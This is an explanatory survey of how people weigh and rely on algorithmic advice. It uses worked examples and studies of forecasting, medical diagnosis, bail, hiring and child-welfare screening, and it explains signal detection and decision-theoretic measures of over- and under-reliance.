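The calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that radiologists might change their behaviour if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI found hard. It also considers one condition at a time, although a real X-ray can show several. It reflects the abilities of CheXpert, which dates from 2019, and a more accurate AI should take a larger share of cases.

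### One weight for every case

The radiologists' clinical histories are private information, which a person has and an algorithm lacks. Such information may be crucial in one case and absent in the next, so the weight a person gives to the algorithm should vary from case to case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose that people instead tend to use much the same weight every time, and call this habit naive advice weighting.

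Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 200 coats every week. A manager underestimates ordinary sales by 30 but knows when a promotion will add 80. The manager always gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5:

| Week | Algorithm | Manager alone | Half of each | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 200 | 250 | 225 | 280 |
| No promotion | 200 | 170 | 185 | 200 |

The manager relies on the algorithm too much in the promotion week and too little in the ordinary week. A different fixed weight would not solve this. Ignoring the algorithm leaves an error of 30 in both weeks, and adopting its forecast leaves an error of 80 in the promotion week and 0 in the ordinary week. The manager should start from the algorithm's forecast of 200 and add 80 only when there is a promotion.

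Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants did tend towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and errors fell by 25%. This helps because a manager who knows that the algorithm doesn't account for promotions also knows when to overrule it. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, which reduced errors by 34%.

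Another solution, proposed in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, is to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what they know, instead of asking for their own forecast. The manager would then answer "80" or "0", and the mistaken view of ordinary sales would not affect the calculation. The paper proves that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. It is less clear how to apply the method to an X-ray, where a radiologist may not know which details the AI has already taken into account.

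### When thinking is costly

So far we have assumed that a person's own estimate is fixed before the advice arrives. But people can choose how hard to think, and advice may change that choice. Economists model this choice with rational inattention, a theory that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt review. Under this theory, people can't absorb all the available information, so they choose what to pay attention to.

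Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Human and Machine*, apply this theory to machine advice. A doctor must decide whether a patient has a disease. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and before examining the patient the doctor puts the chance of disease at μ. Thinking reduces the doctor's uncertainty, which the model measures by entropy:

H(μ) = −μ·ln(μ) − (1 − μ)·ln(1 − μ)

The model subtracts λ from the doctor's payoff for each unit of reduction in uncertainty, so a high λ describes someone who is tired, rushed or busy with other tasks. The best strategy is a form of logit choice. If p is the overall share of patients the doctor diagnoses with the disease, the log-odds of diagnosing a patient who has it are ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/λ. The sensitivity parameter in a logit model may therefore partly measure how easy it is for someone to think.

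Let r = e^(1/λ). The doctor thinks only if μ lies between 1/(r + 1) and r/(r + 1), and is then right with probability r/(r + 1). Outside that range, the more likely answer is already good enough, so the doctor gives it without thinking. If r is 4, the limits are 20% and 80%, and a doctor who thinks is right 80% of the time.

Now add a machine that clears some patients, always correctly, and flags the rest. In the table, a flag raises the chance of disease from 15% to 50% in one clinic and from 25% to 90% in another:

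| Clinic | Machine | Accuracy | False alarms | Missed cases | Cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% have the disease | No | 85% | 0% | 15% | 0 |
| 15% have the disease | Yes | 94% | 3% | 3% | 0.04 |
| 25% have the disease | No | 80% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 0.04 |
| 25% have the disease | Yes | 97% | 2.8% | 0% | 0 |

In the clinic where the disease is more common, the doctor used to examine patients carefully and now accepts every flag instead. In the other clinic, the doctor used to send everyone home without much thought and now considers the flagged patients. A doctor with more time (an r of 99) would have examined everyone in this second clinic even without the machine, and the machine would have halved that effort. Boyacı and colleagues find that machines make people think more when thinking is hardest for them, though a busy hospital might hope for the reverse.

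False alarms rise in both clinics even though overall accuracy improves. In this model they result from a sensible decision not to check, but an experimenter who counted the false alarms among accepted flags would call them over-reliance.

The model also predicts that higher stakes reduce such acceptance. If a correct decision becomes worth 2, the upper limit rises from 80% to 94%, and the doctor starts checking flags that are right 90% of the time. By contrast, when beliefs are fixed and both errors are equally bad, higher stakes never change which option is better. In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that task difficulty and pay for accuracy both affected over-reliance, which supports a role for effort and reward.

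In Boyacı and colleagues' model, advice always improves accuracy on average, but it did not do so for the radiologists. The model assumes that the machine never wrongly clears a patient and that people know exactly what a flag means, whereas the radiologists misjudged what the AI's predictions added to their own. The effort of thinking can explain why people leave advice unchecked, but not why they misinterpret it. *Beyond the Black Box* extends this approach to machines that make mistakes and explain their recommendations.

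### Recommendations with written reasons

Language models can argue fluently for any recommendation, which could either help people check it or persuade them to accept it unchecked. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an online summary, describes a recent experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw its written reasons. The summary reports that an explanation can make a recommendation more persuasive without making people's decisions more accurate. The experiment measured accuracy against the judgement of four experts, but which entries deserve to pass is partly a matter of taste, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

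One explanation is that thinking takes effort. Suppose a recommendation is right 70% of the time, and an evaluator has the same limits as the doctor with an r of 4. When the recommendation comes without reasons, the evaluator correctly believes it has a 70% chance of being right, thinks about the entry and reaches 80% accuracy. Well-written reasons raise that belief to 85%, although the recommendation is no more accurate. The evaluator then accepts it without thinking, and accuracy falls to 70%.

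Reasons would have the opposite effect if they made checking easier, for example by pointing to the page of a proposal that contains a fatal flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations have often failed to help in experiments partly because they did not make the AI's answer much easier to verify. Researchers could test this by giving people equally persuasive reasons that differ only in how long they take to check.

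Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments are consistent with both parts of this account. A language model's wrong answers made people more confident, and paying people for correct answers limited the damage. But the questions were about details that people either remembered or didn't, so thinking harder could have helped only a little.

The weight of advice is hard to measure in longer written tasks because there is no midpoint between, for example, two travel plans. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* compares the final text with the advice, but this only partly solves the problem, because a person can write a similar plan without seeing the advice. Researchers would also need a draft written before the advice to see how far the person moved towards it.

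## Telling correct advice from incorrect advice

The weight of advice measures how far people move towards a recommendation, but not whether they move further when the recommendation is right. Two people who each accept 80% of an AI's advice can get very different results if one rejects mostly incorrect advice and the other rejects advice at random. Signal detection theory separately measures people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice (discrimination) and their general readiness to accept advice.

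### Hits, false alarms and cutoffs

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so no rule could avoid every error.

Suppose an inspector rejects every item above some cutoff length. Rejecting a defective item is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting an intact item is a false alarm. A lower cutoff produces more hits but also more false alarms.

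Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average lengths of the two kinds of item, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of lengths follow bell curves of the same width, researchers can calculate it from the hit rate (HR) and the false alarm rate (FAR):

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The same two rates also give the response bias c, which shows where the inspector has put the cutoff:

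c = −½ × (z(HR) + z(FAR))

A c of zero means the cutoff is halfway between the two averages. A negative c means the inspector readily calls items defective, and a positive c means the inspector hesitates to do so.

The students also saw a red or green light from an automatic classifier. The better of two classifiers had a d′ of 2.3 and showed red for 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones, so a red light was about seven times as likely for a defective item as for an intact one. An inspector who sees the light should use two cutoffs for calling an item defective, a lower one after red and a higher one after green. The gap between the cutoffs measures how much weight the inspector gives the light.

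For students whose own d′ was 1, the ideal gap was 3.9 standard deviations, but the average gap was 2.0. A gap of 2.0 would have been ideal if a red light had a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. With the classifier's help, these students reached a d′ of 2.0, so they would have done better by always following it. Students whose own d′ was 2.3 reached 2.6 with the same classifier, which was higher than either could achieve alone.

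### Responding to alarms and relaxing during silence

Many warning systems either sound an alarm or stay silent. Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people's responses to the two are distinct, and called them compliance and reliance. Compliant operators act when the alarm sounds, and reliant operators get on with other work while it is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as the tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as accurate. This is narrower than the meaning in research on AI advice, where reliance means following a system whatever its output.

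Meyer's later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), analysed how people should respond to warnings. Compliance should depend on how often an alarm is genuine, and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. Suppose a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire. Its owner has good reason to check the kitchen before calling the fire brigade, and to assume there is no fire while the detector is silent.

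People do not keep the two responses this separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge for failures. The gauge was hard to read, and its safe range changed in each of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures.

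Students whose alarm missed failures still responded to every alarm it gave, but they relied less on its silence. When nothing was wrong and the alarm was silent, they correctly did nothing 82% of the time, compared with 93% for students with the perfect alarm. False alarms affected how students responded to both alarms and silence. Students whose alarm gave false alarms responded to only 35% of the false alarms. They also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they were watching the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure.

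Dixon and colleagues interpret this as a loss of reliance, but it may have been sensible preparation. The alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and was false in nearly half of those, so students could expect to need to check the gauge soon. Working out the safe range in advance would have made the check quicker.

A later experiment gave people only one task, which makes this explanation less likely. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) asked 60 students to search blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3. In some trials, a cue appeared before the grid. Red meant that a 3 was present, and green meant that it was not. The researchers measured compliance by how far a red cue lowered a student's cutoff and reliance by how far a green cue raised it, compared with trials without a cue.

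In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students raised their cutoff after a green cue if red cues were right 95% of the time, but not if red cues were right only 75% of the time. The less accurate red cues therefore led students to ignore accurate green cues. But students responded to red cues about equally whether green cues were right 95% or 75% of the time, although with 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

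The earlier explanation that false alarms are easier to notice than misses can't easily account for this asymmetry, because both cues were equally visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting an all-clear. In all four groups, students with cues told targets from non-targets less well than they would have by following every cue.

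Evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less compliant, and others in which the number of false alarms hardly affected compliance.

An AI adviser that answers every question can still be more reliable when it gives one answer than when it gives another. For example, a loan system may be right 60% of the time when it predicts default and 95% of the time when it predicts repayment. A loan officer's overall rate of accepting the system's advice would not show whether the officer had noticed this difference.

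### When being selective pays

To apply signal detection theory to advice, researchers treat the correctness of the advice as the thing to detect. A hit is now accepting correct advice, and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. If there are two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p, the user's accuracy is

accuracy = p·HR + (1 − p)(1 − FAR)

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a user accepts 80% of its correct advice and 60% of its incorrect advice. The user's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 70%. This user has some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but would have been more accurate (75%) by accepting everything, because rejecting correct advice loses 15 percentage points and rejecting incorrect advice gains only 10.

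Being selective beats always accepting only if the gain is larger than the loss, which requires

(1 − FAR) / (1 − HR) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is how many times more likely the user is to reject incorrect advice than correct advice. The right side is the odds that the AI is right. In the example, the user is twice as likely to reject incorrect advice but would need to be more than three times as likely. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 9, and at 99% it would have to exceed 99. As an AI becomes more accurate, it becomes harder for people to improve results by overruling it.

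A user with limited discrimination can still meet this condition by rejecting advice only when the evidence against it is strong. The best response bias is −ln(p/(1 − p))/d′. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, this gives:

| User's d′ | Accuracy with no bias (c = 0) | Accuracy with the best bias | Share of all advice accepted with the best bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 75.1% | 99% |
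| 1 | 69% | 77.7% | 89% |
| 2 | 84% | 87.3% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 94.5% | 76% |

The user in the example has a d′ of 0.59. With the best bias, this user would accept 98% of correct advice and 94% of incorrect advice, for an accuracy of 75.3%. That is five points higher than before but hardly higher than the accuracy from accepting everything. The user would need better discrimination to do much better than the AI.

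These figures apply when both kinds of error are equally harmful. If accepting bad advice is three times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the ratio in the example only has to exceed 1, and the user is right to be selective.

### Better decisions from more acceptance

A display can improve people's decisions without helping them recognise when advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or all of these.

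The researchers measured "appropriate reliance" as the share of final decisions that were correct. It rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with all the additions. The last two rows of the table apply the formulas for d′ and c to the acceptance rates:

| | Overall advice only | All additions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Accepted incorrect advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
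| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.56 |

Participants accepted more correct advice and more incorrect advice. The change in bias alone would have produced about four of the five points gained in accuracy, and the small change in d′ could easily be due to chance. Even the best group would have done better by accepting all the advice.

Participants accepted the advice more often when they saw that the separate conclusions from photographs and specifications agreed, but seeing the two conflict did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time in both cases. Expecting the advice to be more reliable when the conclusions agreed may have been reasonable, because two sources that agree are often right in other settings.

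Participants received a fixed payment, so they had no financial reason to look for errors. They also saw the advice at the same time as the car, so some of those who "accepted" it would have given the same answer without it.

### Letting a second person break the tie

If people are poor at judging advice, an organisation could collect their answers before showing them any advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

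The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its advice.

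The difference comes from cases where the person and the AI disagree, since both procedures normally keep an answer they agree on. On average, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse in 13. When they disagreed, people who received advice switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong.

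Berger and colleagues blame both too little acceptance and poor discrimination, but they don't calculate how much each contributes overall. Their averages allow a rough estimate. The table shows how many of the 34 disagreements each method would settle correctly:

| Who settles the disagreement | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advised person | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
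| A second person | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always the AI | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |
| An advised person with the same d′ and the best bias | 19.1 | 2.4 | 21.5 |
| Someone who always knows who is right | 21.0 | 13.0 | 34.0 |

People who receive advice fall 16.5 cases short of a perfect score. Accepting more advice would recover 4 of these, about a quarter, and recovering the other 12.5 would require them to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

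Compared with the tree, however, advised people's main problem is that they accept the AI's advice too rarely. Tie-breakers, who don't judge advice at all, separate the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones with a d′ of about 0.48, barely above the 0.43 of advised people. The tree does better mostly because it sides with the AI in more disagreements, and on these averages, always siding with the AI would do just as well.

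The results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice. But if everyone's errors were independent, the tree would be right only about 70% of the time on this task, far below the AI alone, because the tie-breaker would be little better than chance. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their response bias was already close to neutral, and they could have matched the tree only with much better discrimination.

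The tree also needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while advice needs only one. An organisation willing to pay for a second person could instead ask them to review disputed cases with the advice in view, but the researchers did not test this. They also built the tree's decisions by combining answers that people had given alone, and tie-breakers might answer differently if they knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed.

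### Accepting the wrong amount or the wrong cases

Signal detection theory can be used to work out how readily a person should accept advice, given their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu and colleagues instead take the amount of advice a person accepts as given and ask how well a rational person could do by accepting the same amount.

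Suppose a loan officer and an AI each assess 100 applicants. They agree about 60 and are right about 54 of those. They disagree about 20 salaried applicants, of whom the AI is right about 18, and about 20 self-employed applicants, of whom it is right about 8. The officer is right about the rest. The framework compares four scores:

- The rational baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following one's own answer. The AI alone gets 54 + 18 + 8, or 80, and the officer alone gets 68, so the baseline is 80.
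- The rational benchmark is the best score from choosing between the two answers case by case, using the information available. Following the AI only for salaried applicants gives 54 + 18 + 12, or 84.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score for a rational person who has to accept the AI's answer as often as the real person did when the two disagreed.
- Behavioural performance is the real person's score.

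The gap between the two benchmarks is the reliance loss, caused by accepting too much or too little. The gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the real score is the discrimination loss, caused by accepting advice in the wrong cases. Now take two officers who make the same number of correct decisions on average:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer for salaried applicants | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
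| Accepts it for self-employed applicants | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 84 | 76 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 8 |
| Discrimination loss | 8 | 0 |

Officer A accepts the right amount of advice but for the wrong applicants, and needs to learn that the AI is weak on self-employed people. Officer B already overrules the AI only where that can make sense, and needs to learn how good it is on the other applicants. Accepting all of the AI's advice would raise Officer A's score from 76 to 80, but accepting the same amount as now for the right applicants would raise it to 84.

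The framework divides both losses by the most that combining the two sources could add, which is the difference between the rational benchmark and the baseline (here 4 decisions). This expresses each loss as a fraction of the possible gain. The difference also shows which experiments had little to gain. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even a rational person would have gained almost nothing from considering the human answers.

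The researchers reanalysed another experiment, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The original team had suspected that explanations did not help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis showed that people did accept more advice than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept advice on. Explanations that only made people more cautious would therefore not have helped much.

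A third reanalysis concerned predictions of rearrest. People who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than people who saw the AI's answer from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the rate at which people accepted the AI's advice closer to the ideal without helping them choose when to accept it.

Discrimination loss can have two causes, which the framework doesn't separate. Officer A might misjudge whether the AI is right or whether their own opinion is right. The framework also applies only when the final decision must be one of the two original answers, so it can't score a sales forecast that falls between them.

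### Scoring decisions by how they turn out

Most experiments use simpler measures that depend on whether the advice was correct. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 count a final decision as over-reliance whenever it matches incorrect advice, even if the person had reached that answer alone. Another 10 use measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which require people to answer before seeing the advice and leave out cases where that first answer matches it.

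von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain these measures and use them to study a tool for telling dengue fever from flu and colds. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. In signal detection terms, these are the hit rate and one minus the false alarm rate, calculated only from disagreements. The ideal value of each is 1.

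People who can't tell perfectly when the AI is right must give up some relative self-reliance to gain relative AI reliance, and vice versa. In Berger and colleagues' data, advised people score 0.34 on relative AI reliance and 0.80 on relative self-reliance. With the same discrimination and the bias that maximizes correct decisions, they would score 0.91 and 0.18. A researcher who looked only at self-reliance would conclude that they had become much worse at resisting bad advice, even though they would be making more correct decisions.

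Outcome measures can also misjudge single decisions. Under these measures, sensibly accepting advice counts as over-reliance if the advice turns out to be wrong, and rejecting well-founded advice on a whim counts as appropriate reliance if the rejection happens to be right. The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer to grade the person's strategy, based on whether the person followed the source with the better expected performance.

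Grading strategies is fairer than grading outcomes but harder, because researchers need to know how likely the advice was to be right given what the person could see, whereas outcome measures need only the correct answers. The rational benchmark can lose this fairness when every case is unique, as with hotel reviews, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. For their main results, Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore treated the recorded outcomes as if a rational person could have predicted them. Such a person picks the correct answer whenever either source has it, so the benchmark again counts reasonable decisions as mistakes and exaggerates the discrimination loss. The researchers also built a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions.

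Experimenters can avoid the problem by controlling how cases arise. Douer and Meyer set the distributions of the rectangles and the accuracy of the light, so they could calculate the best response to each combination of length and colour without using the outcome of any particular item.

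## Estimating reliance from records of real decisions

Researchers who study judges, hiring managers or caseworkers seldom control which cases arise, and mostly work from records of what an algorithm recommended, what an official decided and what happened afterwards. These decisions have real consequences, unlike laboratory judgements about rectangles on a screen. But the records don't directly show whether the algorithm influenced the official, or whether the official was right to overrule it.

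### Agreement without influence

As in experiments on advice, an official and an algorithm can agree simply because both respond to the same facts, such as a defendant's missed court dates.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of agreement in a randomised trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each arrested person, a judge either set cash bail or allowed release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Every case had a recommendation, based mainly on the person's age and criminal history, but the judge saw it in only about half of the cases, chosen at random.

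| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Someone who saw only the last column could therefore mistake agreement in about three out of four cases for reliance on the algorithm.

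### Outcomes for the option not chosen

It is even harder to tell whether overrides are mistakes. Researchers can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date, or how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job. This is called the selective labels problem, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes researchers can observe. The radiology experiment avoided it because specialists could supply a reference answer for every X-ray.

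Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 800, but not all the same ones. They agree on releasing 700 people, of whom 84 (12%) commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or get arrested again. The judge also releases 100 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 20 of them commit misconduct. The judge's misconduct rate is therefore 104 out of 800, or 13%.

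The algorithm's rate depends partly on the 100 people whom it would have released but the judge detained. If a researcher leaves them out, the algorithm's rate is 84 out of 700, or 12%, and the judge seems to do worse. The table shows what the truth might be:

| Misconduct among those 100 people, if released | Algorithm's rate in the records | Algorithm's true rate | Judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
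| 12 | 12% | 12.0% | 13% |
| 20 | 12% | 13.0% | 13% |
| 40 | 12% | 15.5% | 13% |

The records look the same in all three rows. In the last row, the judge did better than the algorithm and had good reasons for detaining people, perhaps threats to witnesses that the algorithm did not take into account. The naive comparison is therefore most unfair to the judges with the best private information.

### Tools that arrive at different times

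The simplest way to measure an algorithm's influence is to compare decisions before and after its introduction. But new tools often arrive with other reforms, which may be the real cause of any change (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*).

If an organisation introduces a tool at different sites on different dates, researchers can compare the change in outcomes at sites that have just adopted it with the change over the same period at sites that have not. This works if outcomes in both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool.

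*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used this method to study a job test at 15 firms that employ low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because turnover was costly. Among workers whose jobs had ended, half had left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. In records of nearly 266,000 hires, workers stayed about 25% longer when managers had the test, after allowing for separate trends at each site.

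That result shows that the test was useful, but not whether managers were right to overrule it. To study overrides, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired only the one with the worse colour. They divided this count by the most exceptions the manager could have made to get an exception rate. Suppose four greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The hired yellow and the three unhired greens make three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, so the exception rate is 3/8. The average rate in the data was 22%.

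Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed in the job for 6% less time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful. The test increased the time workers stayed by about 26% at sites with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at sites with a rate one standard deviation higher.

This doesn't prove that the typical exception was a mistake, because managers with poor judgement in general may also make more exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job later, because their records supply some of the missing outcomes. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too uncertain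 to show a real difference. Both comparisons leave out people whom nobody ever hired, and managers may have had good reasons to reject them.

The researchers also could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned the job down would seem to have made an exception. The results held when they used only groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely.

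### Judges who get their cases by chance

A judge may overrule an algorithm just because they want to release fewer people, even if they agree with it about who is most dangerous. To separate strictness from skill, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk. If a judge who releases 80% of defendants has a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm would have if it released 80%, strictness can't explain the difference.

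The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. In the earlier example, suppose a second judge is randomly assigned similar cases and releases everyone whom the algorithm would release. The second judge's records show the misconduct rate for that whole group, and therefore which row of the table is true. If no judge releases the whole group, researchers can extend the trend among the judges they have. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct and those who release 90% see 13%, extending a straight line gives an estimate of 14% for releasing everyone.

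This method requires that chance determines which judge gets a case, that the trend continues beyond the data, and that judges try to prevent the outcome the researchers measure. The first requirement seems reasonable in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges worked rotating shifts and the defendants they saw within a shift had similar characteristics. The second matters a great deal. When the researchers instead assumed only that detained defendants would all have behaved well or all badly, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

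The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and the 2025 journal version reports the same figure. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the full range of possible outcomes for the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse.

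The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, but this result is less certain. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, which implies a rate of only about 9% among the people they detained. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 16.7%, the rate among detained people would be about 21%, and judges would on average have detained the riskier defendants.

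Despite the lower rate, releasing everyone would raise the number of people who commit misconduct from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

### Either side of a cut-off

Many algorithms turn a score into a recommendation at a fixed cut-off. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike but get different recommendations, so a jump in decisions there is probably due to the recommendation. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that nobody adjusts scores to put particular people on one side of the cut-off.

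*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) applies this design to criminal sentencing in Virginia, where the state recommends alternatives to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low risk scores. In the 2019 version of the paper, offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one. Probation officers or prosecutors fill in the worksheets that produce the scores, so they could in principle move a borderline offender's score across the cut-off.

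A jump at the cut-off shows only how a recommendation affects borderline cases. To estimate the effect of the whole system, Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after Virginia introduced the scores statewide. The overall incarceration rate for eligible offenders did not change. Courts seem to have been harsher on people with high scores and more lenient on people with low ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending.

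A cut-off can also separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already saw risk scores. According to a summary in Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), judges also received recommendations from June 2011, but only in cases with scores below a cut-off. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, although the algorithm's predictions had not changed.

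Albright suggests that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging for judges, who could now point to official advice if a released defendant committed a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess model this kind of change in preferences. Alternatively, judges may have learned from the recommendations how lenient the state wanted them to be. Either way, a model in which advice affects only beliefs about the defendant would miss the effect.

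### Scores that were wrong by accident

Software faults can create natural experiments too. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing risk scores from 1 to 20 to workers at its child-welfare hotline, who decide which calls to investigate. For some calls with high scores, workers could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. A fault then made the system read some facts about families as zero, so some displayed scores were wrong.

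Researchers who recalculate the scores can make two comparisons. If two calls should both have scored 12 but one showed 18, any difference in how workers treat them measures the influence of the displayed score. If two calls both showed 18 but one should have scored 12, a difference in treatment indicates that workers notice errors. Neither comparison requires knowing what later happened to the children.

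In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, but were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

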